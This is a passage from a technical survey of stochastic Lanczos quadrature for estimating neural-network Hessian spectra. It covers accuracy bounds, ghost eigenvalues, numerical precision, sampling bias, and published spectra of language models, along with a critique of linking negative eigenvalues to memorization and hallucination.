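Dividing any polynomial of degree 2m − 1 or less by Pₘ gives a quotient and a remainder, both of degree below m. Because of the quotient's degree, its product with Pₘ averages to zero over the weighted spectrum. The product is also zero at every Ritz value, so it adds nothing to the quadrature sum. Only the remainder contributes to the average and the sum, and the m weights make the sum exact for polynomials of degree below m.

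### Two steps on a three-by-three matrix

Let A be the diagonal matrix diag(10, 1, 0), and let the probe be (1, 1, 1)/√3, so that each eigenvalue has weight 1/3. The first step of the algorithm gives

- Aq₁ = (10, 1, 0)/√3 and α₁ = 11/3 ≈ 3.67,
- z = (19, −8, −11)/(3√3) after the subtraction, with length β₁ ≈ 4.50,
- q₂ = (19, −8, −11)/√546.

The second step gives α₂ ≈ 6.73, so T = [3.67 4.50; 4.50 6.73].

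| | True spectrum | After two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Large eigenvalue | 10, with weight 0.33 | 9.95, with weight 0.34 |
| Small eigenvalues | 1 and 0, each with weight 0.33 | 0.45, with weight 0.66 |

After two products, the estimate is close to the top eigenvalue but merges the two small ones. Multiplying the weights by 3 gives counts of about one eigenvalue near 9.95 and about two near 0.45. The first three moments are exact, at 11/3, 101/3 and 1001/3, but the fourth is about 3,319 instead of 3,334. A third step would recover all three eigenvalues exactly.

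The estimate of the top eigenvalue is accurate because that eigenvalue dominates the higher moments. It contributes 1,000 to the third moment, while the other two eigenvalues together contribute 1. More generally, Ritz values converge first at the edges of a spectrum, so *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) can use a moderate Lanczos depth to estimate the extreme eigenvalues of matrices with up to 10⁸ rows.

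A Ritz value inside the spectrum need not be near any eigenvalue, and the matrix above has no eigenvalue at 0.45. Meterez and colleagues describe each Ritz value as representing a group of eigenvalues and carrying the group's total weight, though they call this description imprecise.

Merging is a particular problem around zero. *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* also estimates the share of negative eigenvalues, by summing the weights of Ritz values below a small negative threshold. With diag(10, 1, −1) as the example's matrix and the same probe, two steps give Ritz values of 9.81 and −0.20, the latter with weight 0.65. Unless the threshold excluded −0.20, the estimated share would be 65%, although the true share is one third. Correcting this would take a third step. More probes would not help, because every probe of random signs gives the same answer for a diagonal matrix.

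### Averaging over probes

Stochastic Lanczos quadrature (SLQ) runs the Lanczos algorithm from s independent probes and averages the results. The estimated spectral density has a spike of height ωₖ/s at each Ritz value θₖ from each run. For any function f, averaging Σₖ ωₖf(θₖ) over the probes and multiplying by p gives an estimate of the trace of f(A), which is the sum of f over the eigenvalues of A.

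The method has two sources of error. The weights (v·uᵢ)² differ from 1/p by chance, and using more probes reduces this error. The m Ritz values summarize each weighted spectrum coarsely, and only more Lanczos steps can improve this. Running s probes for m steps each takes s times m matrix-vector products, so if that total is fixed, using more probes leaves fewer steps for each.

Meterez and colleagues found that one random probe was enough on their 168-million-parameter model, and ran it for 1,200 steps. They report that Granziol and Juarev's runs on much larger models were only about 10 to 20 steps deep, which leaves the small eigenvalues poorly resolved. Favoring more steps over more probes makes sense when each Ritz value in the tail represents thousands of eigenvalues, because the probe's random weights on them largely average out within a single run, but it is less safe for counting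 a few outliers.

SLQ can also estimate the spectrum of each part of the Hessian separately, because each part has its own matrix-vector product. This shows which part the outliers and the bulk (the dense mass of eigenvalues around zero) come from, which a plot of the full Hessian's spectrum cannot show. Papyan did this for image classifiers in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018), one of the first uses of Lanczos spectra on deep networks. The outliers came from the Gauss-Newton matrix G, and most of the bulk came from the residual term R.

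### The kernel polynomial method

The kernel polynomial method uses the same kind of moments but produces a smooth curve instead of spikes. The user first rescales the matrix so that all its eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1. The method then uses Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family on this interval. Each new polynomial is 2x times the previous one minus the one before that. Applying the same recurrence to vectors gives the average of each polynomial over the weighted spectrum, and these averages become the coefficients of a series for the density.

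Truncating the series creates ripples in the estimated density and can even make it negative. Damping factors that shrink the higher terms prevent this, but they also blur the curve. The blur is proportional to the width of the whole interval, so one large outlier makes the estimate of the bulk coarser. SLQ handles outliers better because it can place one Ritz value on each and the rest in the bulk. It also does not require the range of the spectrum in advance.

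Chen and colleagues recommend running Lanczos even when the goal is a smooth curve, then computing the Chebyshev averages from the small matrix T. The program does the slow matrix-vector products only once, and the user can try different intervals and amounts of damping with almost no extra computation. The usual argument for the kernel polynomial method is that Lanczos is numerically unstable unless the program keeps reorthogonalizing its vectors, but Chen and colleagues think this worry is exaggerated.

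### Starting from the gradient

The Lanczos algorithm can start from any nonzero vector, and Meterez and colleagues also start it from the gradient g. The weight of each eigenvalue is then (g·uᵢ)²/‖g‖², the share of the gradient's squared length that lies along the eigenvector uᵢ. The Ritz values and their weights show how much of the gradient lies in sharply curved directions and how much lies in flat ones. Averaging over several starts is unnecessary because the gradient is the object of study, not a random sample.

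The result can indicate where there is still loss to remove. Along an eigenvector with positive eigenvalue λᵢ, a step of length t changes a quadratic loss by t(g·uᵢ) + ½λᵢt². The best step lowers it by (g·uᵢ)²/2λᵢ. Suppose the gradient has slope 1 along two eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 10 and 1. Each accounts for half of its squared length, but the possible improvement is 0.05 along the sharp one and 0.5 along the flat one. (For a negative eigenvalue the formula has no such meaning, because the quadratic has no lowest point in that direction.)

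Estimating the gradient's squared component along the i-th eigenvector, (g·uᵢ)², takes two runs, one started from the gradient g and one from a random probe. The gradient run estimates how much of the gradient's squared norm lies along eigenvectors with eigenvalues above a given threshold, and the random run estimates how many eigenvalues are above it. Together they give the cumulative sum of (g·uⱼ)² over the largest i eigenvalues. The slope of this sum as a function of i is the contribution of a single direction.

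Taking the slope of an estimated curve magnifies its errors, so Meterez and colleagues first average over a window around each index i, from i/2 to 2i. For the 1,000th eigenvalue, the window runs from the 500th to the 2,000th. The smoothed result is therefore evidence about broad bands of the spectrum, not about individual eigenvectors.

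## What the accuracy guarantees cover

Stochastic Lanczos quadrature (SLQ) replaces billions of eigenvalues with a few weighted spikes. The theory mostly measures its error as the Wasserstein distance between the true and approximate spectra. For two lists of p eigenvalues, this is the average absolute difference between matching entries after both lists are sorted. *Improved Spectral Density Estimation via Explicit and Implicit Deflation* (Bhattacharjee, Jayaram and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes it as the average error of the eigenvalue estimates. When the weights are unequal, the distance is the area between the two cumulative curves, which show the fraction of the spectrum at or below each value.

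In the three-by-three example, the eigenvalues were 10, 1 and 0, and two Lanczos steps gave spikes at 9.95 and 0.45. The distance between the true and estimated spectra is 0.40, or 4% of the spectral range (the largest eigenvalue minus the smallest).

### The theorem and its numbers

Chen, Trogdon and Ubaru (2021), in *Analysis of stochastic Lanczos quadrature for spectrum approximation*, proved a bound for s random probes of depth m on a p-by-p matrix. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most t times the spectral range if

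m > 12/t + ½ and s > 4 ln(2p/δ) / ((p + 2)t²).

The proof bounds the two sources of error separately. For any threshold, the weight that a probe gives to the eigenvalues below it follows a beta distribution that narrows as p grows, so larger matrices need fewer probes. The condition on m comes from comparing the spikes with the probe's weighted spectrum, which give every polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1 the same average. The Wasserstein distance between them is the largest possible difference between their averages of a function whose slope never exceeds 1. A polynomial of degree 2m − 1 can approximate any such function to within a constant times the eigenvalue range divided by m, so the distance is also at most a constant times the range divided by m.

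The following figures for a matrix with a billion rows follow from the papers' formulas, though the papers do not work through this case. For t = 1% and δ = 1%, the theorem requires 1,201 steps. The formula for s gives 0.001, so one probe is far more than enough. In their later paper, Chen and colleagues reduced the condition on depth to m ≥ π/t, which gives 315 steps.

The guarantees are much weaker for shallow runs. At a depth of 10, the 2021 theorem bounds the error at 126% of the range, which guarantees nothing because two spectra on the same range are never more than 100% apart. The later theorem bounds it at 31%. For comparison, placing every eigenvalue at the midpoint of the range gives an error of at most 50%.

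The 2021 paper also gives a lower bound. For every t, there is a matrix on which SLQ needs at least 1/(8t) products. Its eigenvalues are evenly spaced, which a few spikes approximate poorly. The upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate as t shrinks, but the upper bound has a much larger constant. For a 1% error, the lower bound is only 13 products.

Older theory guaranteed exponentially fast convergence for smoothed versions of the spectrum. But Chen and colleagues calculate that, with a smoothing width from the neural-network literature, the theory requires more than 33,900 steps to guarantee an error below half the highest possible density.

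### Outliers barely affect the average

Suppose that 10,000 of the billion eigenvalues equal 1,000 and the rest lie between −1 and 1. The range is about 1,000, so a 1% error allows an average displacement of 10. Moving all 10,000 outliers to zero adds only 10,000 × 1,000 / 10⁹ = 0.01 to the average displacement, and moving the rest to zero adds at most 1. An estimate that sets every eigenvalue to zero is therefore within the allowed error, so the theorem does not guarantee that an estimate will show the outliers or the shape of the bulk.

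Reducing the allowance to 0.01 means setting t to 10⁻⁵. The later theorem then requires about 314,000 steps from each of about 1,000 probes. In total, this is a third of the products needed to recover the whole matrix column by column. Chen mentions a more complicated algorithm that needs only about 1/t products at this accuracy, which is still on the order of 100,000. Chen and colleagues warn that the Wasserstein distance may be unsuitable when one region of the spectrum needs much higher precision than the rest.

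Deflation handles the large eigenvalues separately. The algorithm of Bhattacharjee and colleagues first computes up to l of the largest eigenvalues (in absolute value) and their eigenvectors. It removes those directions, estimates the density of what remains, and adds the large eigenvalues back with their correct weight. The error is about ε times the size of the next largest eigenvalue, instead of ε times the largest. The algorithm takes on the order of l log p + 1/ε matrix-vector products, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that any method based on such products needs at least order l + 1/ε of them to reach this error.

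In the example, removing the 10,000 outliers leaves eigenvalues of size at most 1. With ε at 0.1%, the error is about 0.001, which is small enough to certify the outliers. But removing them takes at least on the order of 10,000 products, and storing their eigenvectors takes 40 terabytes.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also show that ordinary SLQ deflates implicitly. The Lanczos algorithm finds the large eigenvalues by itself, and its remaining steps approximate the rest of the spectrum. This helps explain why SLQ does better in practice than the 2021 theorem guarantees.

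The bound for SLQ has an extra term, though, which is roughly l/p times the largest eigenvalue. In the example this term is 0.01 before constants and logarithms, which equals the error from deleting the outliers, so the improved bound cannot guarantee that the outliers appear in the estimate either. SLQ may locate an outlier accurately but still gives it a random weight. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose a variance-reduced version with a tighter bound.

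### What covers the edges

Much simpler mathematics can prove that an outlier exists. A Ritz value is the curvature along an actual direction, its Ritz vector, and no direction has more curvature than the largest eigenvalue. So if a Ritz value is 1,000, some eigenvalue is at least 1,000. More generally, if j Ritz values exceed a threshold, at least j eigenvalues do. This holds for any number of Lanczos steps, provided the matrix-vector products are exact and the Lanczos vectors are perpendicular.

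Convergence theory gives the number of steps needed to find an outlier. After m steps, the largest Ritz value is at least the curvature along any vector made by applying a polynomial of degree m − 1 in A to the probe. Chebyshev polynomials are a good choice because they stay between −1 and 1 on the bulk but grow rapidly outside it.

When a matrix has one eigenvalue of 1,000 and the rest lie between −1 and 1, three matrix-vector products with a typical probe put the largest Ritz value within 0.25 of 1,000. The error bound uses the second-degree Chebyshev polynomial, 2x² − 1, which is about two million at the outlier. Its square, 4 × 10¹², more than makes up for the small squared overlap between the outlier's eigenvector and the probe, typically 10⁻⁹. If the gap below the top eigenvalue is instead only 1% of the width of the rest of the spectrum, the same bound guarantees an error of 1% of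 the range only after about 70 products. Ten products are therefore enough for a well-separated outlier, but may not be for the edge of a continuous spectrum.

**Residual bounds.** Epperly and colleagues recommend monitoring randomized algorithms with error estimates computed during or after the run. Lanczos provides one with almost no extra computation. For a Ritz value θ with Ritz vector y, the length of Ay − θy equals βₘ times the absolute value of the last entry of the matching eigenvector of T. Some eigenvalue of A must lie within that distance of θ. In the three-by-three example, β₂ is 0.86, so one eigenvalue must lie within 0.70 of the Ritz value 9.95 and another within 0.50 of the Ritz value 0.45. The actual distances are 0.05 and 0.45. The bound shows that at least one eigenvalue is near each Ritz value, but not how many are.

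**Bands on eigenvalue counts.** For a threshold x between two Ritz values, the 2021 paper bounds the probe's true weight at or below x. The lower bound sums the estimated weights of the Ritz values below x, except the one closest to x. The upper bound sums the weights of all the Ritz values below x and the first one above it. Widening these bounds to allow for the probe's randomness gives a band on the fraction of eigenvalues at or below x. For the Hessian of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, Chen and colleagues found with 99% probability that roughly 94–99% of the eigenvalues lie between −0.1 and 0.1.

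These bands are very wide when the Ritz value next to the threshold x carries most of the weight. In neural networks, a Ritz value near zero often does. A Gauss-Radau rule avoids this problem by placing one quadrature point at x. The program adds one row and column to T, using the βₘ it already has, and chooses the new diagonal entry so that x is an eigenvalue of the enlarged matrix. Only the weight at x is then uncertain, and the program needs no further matrix-vector products.

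With the threshold at 5 in the three-by-three example, the ordinary band runs from 0 to 1 and is useless. The Gauss-Radau rule gives:

| Quadrature point | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.39 | 0.646 |
| 5 (fixed) | 0.028 |
| 10.05 | 0.326 |

The weight below 5 is therefore between 0.646 and 0.674. The true value is 0.667, since two of the three equally weighted eigenvalues are below 5.

The randomness of the probe makes counts of small groups imprecise. The beta distribution in the 2021 paper implies that the estimated count of k outliers in a very large matrix has a standard deviation of about √(2k), which is 141 for 10,000 outliers and 4.5 for ten. One probe can therefore count a large group of outliers to within a few percent, as long as a narrow band shows that the threshold lies in a gap. This holds even though the Wasserstein theorem cannot guarantee that the group exists.

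**The λ₁/m² rule of thumb.** If the eigenvalues fill the interval from zero to λ₁, a run of depth m resolves them down to about λ₁/m². This is because a Chebyshev polynomial of degree m satisfies Tₘ(cos φ) = cos(mφ), so it oscillates on a scale of 1/m in the angle φ. Near the ends of the interval, cos φ changes only with the square of the angle, so the scale there is 1/m². For λ₁ = 1,000, the resolution is 10 at depth 10 and about 0.0007 at depth 1,200.

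This rule is a heuristic rather than a guarantee, and it works better for the Gauss-Newton matrix than for the Hessian. If the Hessian has eigenvalues down to −1, zero is no longer at the edge of the spectrum. The same Chebyshev argument then gives a resolution near zero of about 0.03 at depth 1,200, about forty times coarser. But when a few isolated outliers set λ₁, the rule predicts a coarser resolution than Lanczos achieves, because Lanczos converges to those outliers in a few steps.

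### Inexact products

These results assume that every matrix-vector product is exact and uses the same symmetric matrix. Finite differences and rounding break this assumption. Granziol and Juarev expect an error of about 10⁻² in bfloat16, so a curvature measured as 0.005 could actually be negative. The measured share of negative eigenvalues is therefore especially sensitive to these errors.

Granziol and Juarev also bound how far such errors move the Ritz values, and this bound shrinks as the model grows. However, they assume that the errors are unbiased and independent from one step to the next. Finite-difference truncation and rounding errors don't behave like independent noise, because truncation error depends on the direction in a fixed way, and rounding a small perturbation into large weights may shrink every product.

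A quick test compares uᵀ(Av) with vᵀ(Au) for two random vectors u and v, which are equal when A is symmetric. This can reveal noise, but it misses an error that scales all products by the same factor. To catch that error, one can compute Ay for a Ritz vector y with an independent method, such as exact differentiation or higher precision, and compare yᵀAy with the Ritz value. Chen notes that the local errors of a whole run can be computed afterwards in a similar way.

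### Lost orthogonality and ghost eigenvalues

The Lanczos vectors lose orthogonality through rounding error just as a Ritz value converges to an eigenvalue. By then, new vectors should have almost no component along that eigenvector, but rounding reintroduces a tiny one. If the outlier eigenvalue is 1,000 and the bulk has size 1, each step multiplies that component by a thousand or more, so a float32 error of 10⁻⁷ can grow into a second copy of the outlier in about three steps.

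These copies are called ghost eigenvalues. In one of Chen's examples, the largest true eigenvalues were 1000.00, 588.17 and 345.97. Without reorthogonalization, the algorithm returned 1000.00 three times and 588.17 twice. Counting these Ritz values would have given five outliers instead of two. When ghost eigenvalues appear, the proof that j large Ritz values imply j large eigenvalues no longer applies.

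The density estimate is affected much less. Anne Greenbaum showed, in work that Chen summarizes, that the computed T is what exact Lanczos would produce for a larger matrix whose eigenvalues form tight clusters around the original ones. Each cluster has nearly the same total weight as the original eigenvalue, so the ghosts split that weight rather than adding to it. In two tests by Chen and colleagues, runs with and without reorthogonalization gave very different matrices T. Even so, the Chebyshev moments computed from Lanczos output differed from those computed directly with the Chebyshev recurrence only in the 12th digit in one test and the 14th in the other. The main effect on the density estimate is delay, because the algorithm wastes steps finding the same eigenvalues again. The 2021 paper found that the delay was worst for spectra with isolated large eigenvalues, which are common in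 neural networks.

Computing inner products between different Lanczos vectors, which should be zero, directly checks for loss of orthogonality. For isolated outliers, keeping the first few vectors is probably enough, because these contain the outliers' directions. Nearly identical Ritz values are another warning sign, because in exact arithmetic a run from one probe returns a repeated eigenvalue only once. But inexact products make ghosts harder to recognize. According to the analysis by Granziol and Juarev, errors in the products push the copies apart, and the separation grows as the run continues. A ghost can then look like a separate outlier.

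Full reorthogonalization removes the components along all earlier vectors, so it has to store those vectors, which takes 4.8 terabytes for 1,200 steps on a billion parameters. Granziol and Juarev describe a version that needs less storage because it keeps only a sliding window of recent vectors, but it cannot remove components along vectors that have left the window. Selective reorthogonalization removes only the components along Ritz vectors that have converged, which suits a spectrum with few outliers.

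### A sample standing in for all the data

Even an exact calculation gives only the Hessian of the examples it used. Granziol and Juarev used 1/200 and 1/1,000 of a dataset in two of their timing tests. The Hessian of such a sample can differ greatly from that of the full data distribution, and none of the theorems above covers this difference.

Suppose the gradient covariance of the full distribution has a billion eigenvalues, all equal to 1. An estimate from a million independent gradients has at most a million nonzero eigenvalues. Its trace is still about a billion, so those eigenvalues average about 1,000. The estimated spectrum has a million large eigenvalues and 999 million zeros, even though the true eigenvalues are all equal.

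Sampling also biases the Hessian's extreme eigenvalues outward. The sample Hessian is correct on average, but its largest eigenvalue is on average at least as large as the true one, because the algorithm picks the direction with the most curvature in that sample. For the same reason, its most negative eigenvalue is on average at least as negative as the true one. More probes do not reduce this bias, because they all use the same sample Hessian.

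Repeating the run on a separate sample and on a larger one shows which features change. Another check takes less compute. It measures the curvature yᵀHy of one sample's top Ritz vector y on a second sample, which needs only one extra product. Since y was chosen without using the second sample, this curvature is on average no larger than the true top eigenvalue. The true value therefore lies between the average results from the two samples, as long as the Lanczos run has converged. In the uniform example, the same check on the gradient covariance would give about 1 instead of 1,000.

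## Measured spectra of language models

Published spectra cover language models from 160 million to 120 billion parameters, but the runs on larger models use fewer Lanczos steps. The longest run took 1,200 steps on one of the smallest models. For a model with 120 billion parameters, the vectors from that many steps would fill 576 terabytes, so researchers stopped after ten.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimated spectra in *WinQ* to explain why training slows down when a model's weights have only one to four bits each.

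| Source | Model | Text | Depth | Format of Lanczos vectors | Reorthogonalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meterez and colleagues | 168 million parameters | 10 million tokens | 1,200 | float32 | full, two passes |
| Granziol and Juarev | Pythia-160M | 1,000 examples from the Pile | unstated | bfloat16 and float32 | full |
| Li and colleagues | LLaMA-3 1B | 200,000 tokens | 100, from 200 probes | unstated | none in the listed algorithm |
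| Granziol | Pythia-12B | samples of the Pile and Wikipedia | 20 | float32 in the error analysis | none |
| Granziol | DeepSeek's 70B distillation | samples of WikiText and RealNews | 10 | float32 in the error analysis | none |
| Granziol and Juarev | OpenAI's 120B open-weight model | WikiText-2, 64-token sequences | 10 | unstated | none |

The Pile is the public collection of text on which the Pythia models trained.

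### A deep spectrum of a small model

Meterez and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers on three billion tokens of web text, using batches of 1, 64 or 1,024 sequences. At 10%, 50% and 100% of training, they measured the Hessian H, the Gauss-Newton matrix G, and preconditioned versions of both. The preconditioning comes from the Adam optimizer, which divides each parameter's update by a running average of that parameter's gradient size. Dividing the curvature by the same averages expresses it in the units in which Adam takes its steps. If P is the diagonal matrix of these averages, P⁻¹H is not symmetric, so the Lanczos algorithm, which needs a symmetric matrix, can use P^(−1/2)HP^(−1/2), which has the same eigenvalues.

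The group ran the algorithm twice on each matrix at each checkpoint, starting once from a random probe and once from the gradient. The 72 runs required 86,400 matrix-vector products, each over 10 million tokens. Without reorthogonalization, the algorithm lost accuracy at around step 100 in every number format the group tried. The group therefore kept all 1,200 vectors from each run, which took up about 750 gigabytes across 16 H100 GPUs, and removed each new vector's components along the earlier ones twice per step.

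They checked the procedure on four matrices with known spectra, two with power-law spectra and two with the spectra estimated for the preconditioned G and H. The estimates were close to the true values even for very small eigenvalues. This validates the algorithm but not the choice of text, so they also repeated a measurement with 100 million tokens and found no significant difference. That comparison used the preconditioned Gauss-Newton matrix, so it is weaker evidence about the Hessian's negative eigenvalues.

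The spectrum often splits into a head of large eigenvalues and a long tail. At batch sizes of 1 and 64, the head has about as many eigenvalues as the vocabulary has tokens (8,192). Image classifiers show a similar pattern, with about as many outliers as classes, and a language model in effect sorts contexts into one class per token. The head's eigenvectors also lie mostly in the unembedding layer, which computes the token scores. A run of 1,200 steps cannot find 8,192 eigenvalues individually, but their combined weight gives their number to within about 2%, by the √(2k) rule from the previous section.

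All the models had the same vocabulary, so the match could still be a coincidence. Training a model with a different vocabulary would test this. At a batch size of 1,024, the head disappears. Meterez and colleagues think that Adam cancels the unembedding layer's curvature completely at this batch size, but only reduces it to its square root at small batch sizes.

In the tail of the spectrum, the i-th eigenvalue falls roughly as i^(−α), with α about 0.96 for G and 0.65 for H. Multiplying i by ten divides the eigenvalue by about 9 for G but only about 4.5 for H. Because both exponents are below 1, the many small eigenvalues dominate the sum. In H's tail, each tenfold range of i adds about 2.2 times as much to the sum as the previous one.

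The exponent hardly depends on batch size or preconditioning, and Meterez and colleagues call the tail "universal". The agreement is clearest for G, between the 100,000th and the 10 millionth eigenvalue. They shifted the curves to meet at the millionth eigenvalue before comparing them, so the models share the tail's shape but not necessarily its level. The 10 millionth eigenvalue is also only 6% of the way down the list of 168 million. H's exponent is less certain than G's, because a run of the same depth resolves H more coarsely near zero. It is not known whether either exponent holds for other model sizes, architectures or optimizers.

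The group used the runs that started at the gradient g to estimate (g·uᵢ)²/λᵢ, which is twice the possible improvement along eigenvector uᵢ. This quantity fell as i^(−β), with β between 0.1 and 0.2 for the preconditioned G and between 0.3 and 0.6 for the preconditioned H. Theories of training commonly assume that β is above 1, which would put most of the possible improvement along the leading eigenvectors. With β at 0.15, each tenfold range of i holds about seven times as much of the possible improvement as the range before it.

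Sampling noise may explain part of this, although the paper does not include the following estimate. If the gradient covariance resembles G, averaging over N tokens leaves noise of about λᵢ/N in (g·uᵢ)², and noise alone would give a β of zero. If the starting gradient came from 10 million tokens, noise would add an apparent improvement of 0.5 over the first 10 million directions. That is substantial compared with the lowest reachable loss, which the group's fits put at about 2.5. Repeating the run with a gradient from many more tokens would show how much of the flat profile is real.

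**Negative eigenvalues.** Both the raw and the preconditioned Hessian have negative eigenvalues. In the preconditioned Hessian, they are as large in magnitude as the positive ones at a batch size of 64, and much larger at 1,024. Meterez and colleagues suspect that the cause is nearly dead neurons, which are almost never active and so receive almost no gradient. Adam's running average for their weights shrinks towards zero, and dividing by it inflates any curvature. For example, a curvature of −0.001 becomes −1,000 if the average is 10⁻⁶. If they are right, the extreme values come mainly from this rescaling and are not evidence of equally extreme curvature in the raw Hessian.

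### Shallow spectra of larger models

Li and colleagues found similar numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues for the transformer layers of LLaMA-3 1B. Over 80,000 steps of training with three-bit weights, the share of eigenvalues between −0.001 and 0.001 rose from 7% to 41%. At the end of training, the largest eigenvalue was about 6 with three-bit weights, 2 with two-bit weights and below 1 with one-bit weights.

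The largest eigenvalues are more reliable than the 41% figure. If eigenvalues fill the range from −6 to 6, a run of 100 steps resolves those near zero only to about 0.1, a hundred times coarser than the threshold of 0.001. In that case, the 41% depends heavily on where a few Ritz values happen to fall, unless the eigenvalues form a tight cluster at zero. Averaging over 200 probes does not improve the resolution.

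For a 70-billion-parameter model, Granziol lists the Ritz values and weights, which show how much of the spectrum ten steps can resolve. On WikiText, one Ritz value at 0.0145 carries essentially all the weight, and the other nine lie between −82,222 and 21,408. Multiplying the weights of those nine by the number of parameters gives about 50 eigenvalues in total, so the Ritz value at 0.0145 represents the remaining roughly 70 billion eigenvalues.

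The first Lanczos coefficient on WikiText, 0.0145, is doubtful too. On RealNews, a collection of news articles, it was 0.000001. Granziol expects another random seed to bring the WikiText value close to zero as well, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap, and numerical error seems likelier. The coefficient is a Hutchinson estimate of the average eigenvalue, and given the listed outliers, it should vary between probes by only about 3 × 10⁻⁶. A true average of 0.0145 is also implausible for a model that works in 16-bit arithmetic, because adding noise of size 10⁻⁴ to every weight would then raise the loss by about 5.

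The RealNews run also shows how soon ghosts can appear. One of its Ritz values, −29,396, has a weight of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁸, about one five-millionth of the average for one eigenvalue. A random probe would give a genuine eigenvalue so little weight about once in 3,000 tries. Granziol saw several ghosts within 25 steps on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and chose ten steps for the largest models partly to avoid them, but even ten may be too many for an exact count. Meterez and colleagues put the limit around step 100, which is compatible with this because ghosts distort a count long before they distort the density.

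Granziol and Juarev also used ten steps for the 120-billion-parameter model, again without reorthogonalization, and found "extremely large negative eigenvalues". The existence of these eigenvalues is the most secure part of the result, because a strongly negative Ritz value requires a direction in which the loss curves strongly downwards, and the weight rounding described earlier would be more likely to shrink the value than to change its sign. But ten steps are too few to determine how many such directions there are or what the bulk of the spectrum looks like.

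### Negative eigenvalues, memorization and hallucination

Granziol and Juarev interpret these negative eigenvalues as a sign that the model has not memorized WikiText, since its loss still falls steeply in some directions. They suggest that this may be related to hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods, because a model can only imperfectly recall text it has not memorized. They call the plot "only indicative" because they do not know the model's training data and lacked the resources to vary the sample size.

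The argument is partly sound. If the fit were perfect, the Hessian would equal G, so a negative eigenvalue shows that the fit is imperfect. But the average loss also shows this, and computing it takes one forward pass.

Even a small error can produce a large negative eigenvalue where the network's output curves sharply, so the eigenvalue's size does not measure how much the model has failed to memorize. A large negative eigenvalue also does not mean that much loss is left to remove. With an eigenvalue of −80,000, a step of 0.005 would lower a quadratic loss by 1. Cross-entropy cannot fall below zero, so the downward curve has to flatten out within a short distance.

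The converse inference also fails, because residuals can cancel, as they did in the two-parameter model at its best fit.

The best available evidence comes from Pythia-12B. Granziol found negative eigenvalues on a small sample of the Pile, but they disappeared on a larger one. On Wikipedia text, which he says the model had not trained on, a larger sample shrank all the eigenvalues but left large negative ones. At first sight, this supports the memorization interpretation, since the negative eigenvalues disappeared only on the training data.

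But if memorization kept the spectrum free of negative eigenvalues, a small sample of memorized passages should be free of them too, because memorization is a property of individual passages. The Pile result looks more like an effect of averaging, in which residuals from many passages cancel when the model's probabilities match the text overall. Sampling error would produce the same trend, because it pushes the extremes of a spectrum outwards. The comparison with Wikipedia is also imperfect, because the Pile includes English Wikipedia.

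A mismatch between predictions and text could also explain the results for the two largest models. Both had further training for dialogue and reasoning, and the 120-billion-parameter model predicted encyclopedia text in 64-token fragments, with little context. Architecture may also contribute. *What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?* (Ormaniec, Dangel and Singh, 2025) cites evidence that self-attention itself produces more negative eigenvalues. Li and colleagues still found negative eigenvalues on training data after 80,000 steps.

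A fair test of whether negative curvature is related to memorization would use a model with known training data, such as Pythia, and compare passages the model can reproduce verbatim with passages it cannot, matched for length, topic and sample size. If negative curvature still differed between the two groups at equal loss, it would provide information about memorization that the loss does not. Testing for a link to hallucination would require a separate comparison between true and false statements, which a spectrum averaged over Wikipedia text cannot provide.

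### Storing Lanczos vectors in half precision

Storing the Lanczos vectors in a 16-bit format halves their memory use, but the two groups that tested this disagree about whether it is safe. Granziol and Juarev recommend bfloat16, which caused only minimal changes in the spectrum of Pythia-160M, apart from slightly broader outliers at one step size. Meterez and colleagues found that float16 storage reduced accuracy, while float32 was as good as float64. Both groups used models of about the same size and reorthogonalized fully.

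Differences in precision do not explain the disagreement, because the group that reported no harm used the less precise format. Bfloat16 keeps 8 significant binary digits, while float16 keeps 11. Float16 has a narrower range and loses relative precision below 6 × 10⁻⁵, which is close to the typical entry of 8 × 10⁻⁵ in a unit vector with 168 million entries. Even so, rounding such a vector changes it by about 0.02% of its length in float16, compared with about 0.16% in bfloat16. Float16 would do worse only if the software replaced its smallest numbers with zero.

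Depth is a better explanation. The table compares the rounding errors with the resolution that the λ₁/m² rule gives at two depths.

| | Relative size |
|---|---|
| Smallest eigenvalue resolved at depth 20 | 2.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Rounding error in bfloat16 | 1.6 × 10⁻³ |
| Rounding error in float16 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Smallest eigenvalue resolved at depth 1,200 | 7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Rounding error in float32 | about 3 × 10⁻⁸ |

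At depth 20, both 16-bit errors are smaller than anything the run can resolve. At depth 1,200, both are far larger than the smallest eigenvalues, while the float32 error is still below them. This matches what Meterez and colleagues observed, including that float64 gave no benefit. The argument is rough because rounding errors in different entries partly cancel, so the true effect may be much smaller than these figures.

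Granziol and Juarev do not give the depth of their test, so the explanation remains unconfirmed. They also judged accuracy by the outliers, which are the easiest part of a spectrum to recover, while Meterez and colleagues needed the tail. They computed their products with finite differences, whose own errors could have hidden a loss of accuracy from storage. Running one model in all three formats at depths of 20, 100 and 1,200, with exact products, would settle the question. Until then, bfloat16 storage is reasonable for finding a few outliers but not for fitting the exponent of a tail.

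### Power laws and generalization

Power-law tails had already appeared in image classifiers. Papyan reported one in the bulk of VGG11's spectrum in a 2019 talk at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics, and *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (2022) focused on them. Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure*, extended the finding to language models. They derive the power law by finding the maximum-entropy distribution, which is the least structured one that satisfies a few constraints.

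Tang and colleagues' boldest claim is that the power-law structure of a language model's spectrum predicts, during training, how well the model will generalize to new text. Measures based on sharpness, such as the largest eigenvalue, often work for image classifiers, but they found them nearly useless for language models. They state the power-law claim more strongly in the abstract in the conference proceedings, where the structure "effectively" predicts generalization, than in the version on their company's research site, where it can "often" do so "in some occasions".

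The weaker version is easier to reconcile with Meterez and colleagues, who found that the tail's shape did not vary with training time or batch size, since a constant exponent cannot track a model's progress. Both results could be right if the head of the spectrum or the tail's level, rather than the tail's exponent, predicts generalization, or if the exponent varies only in conditions that Meterez and colleagues did not test. Measuring generalization and a deep spectrum on the same checkpoints would distinguish these possibilities.

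### How spectra depend on the data

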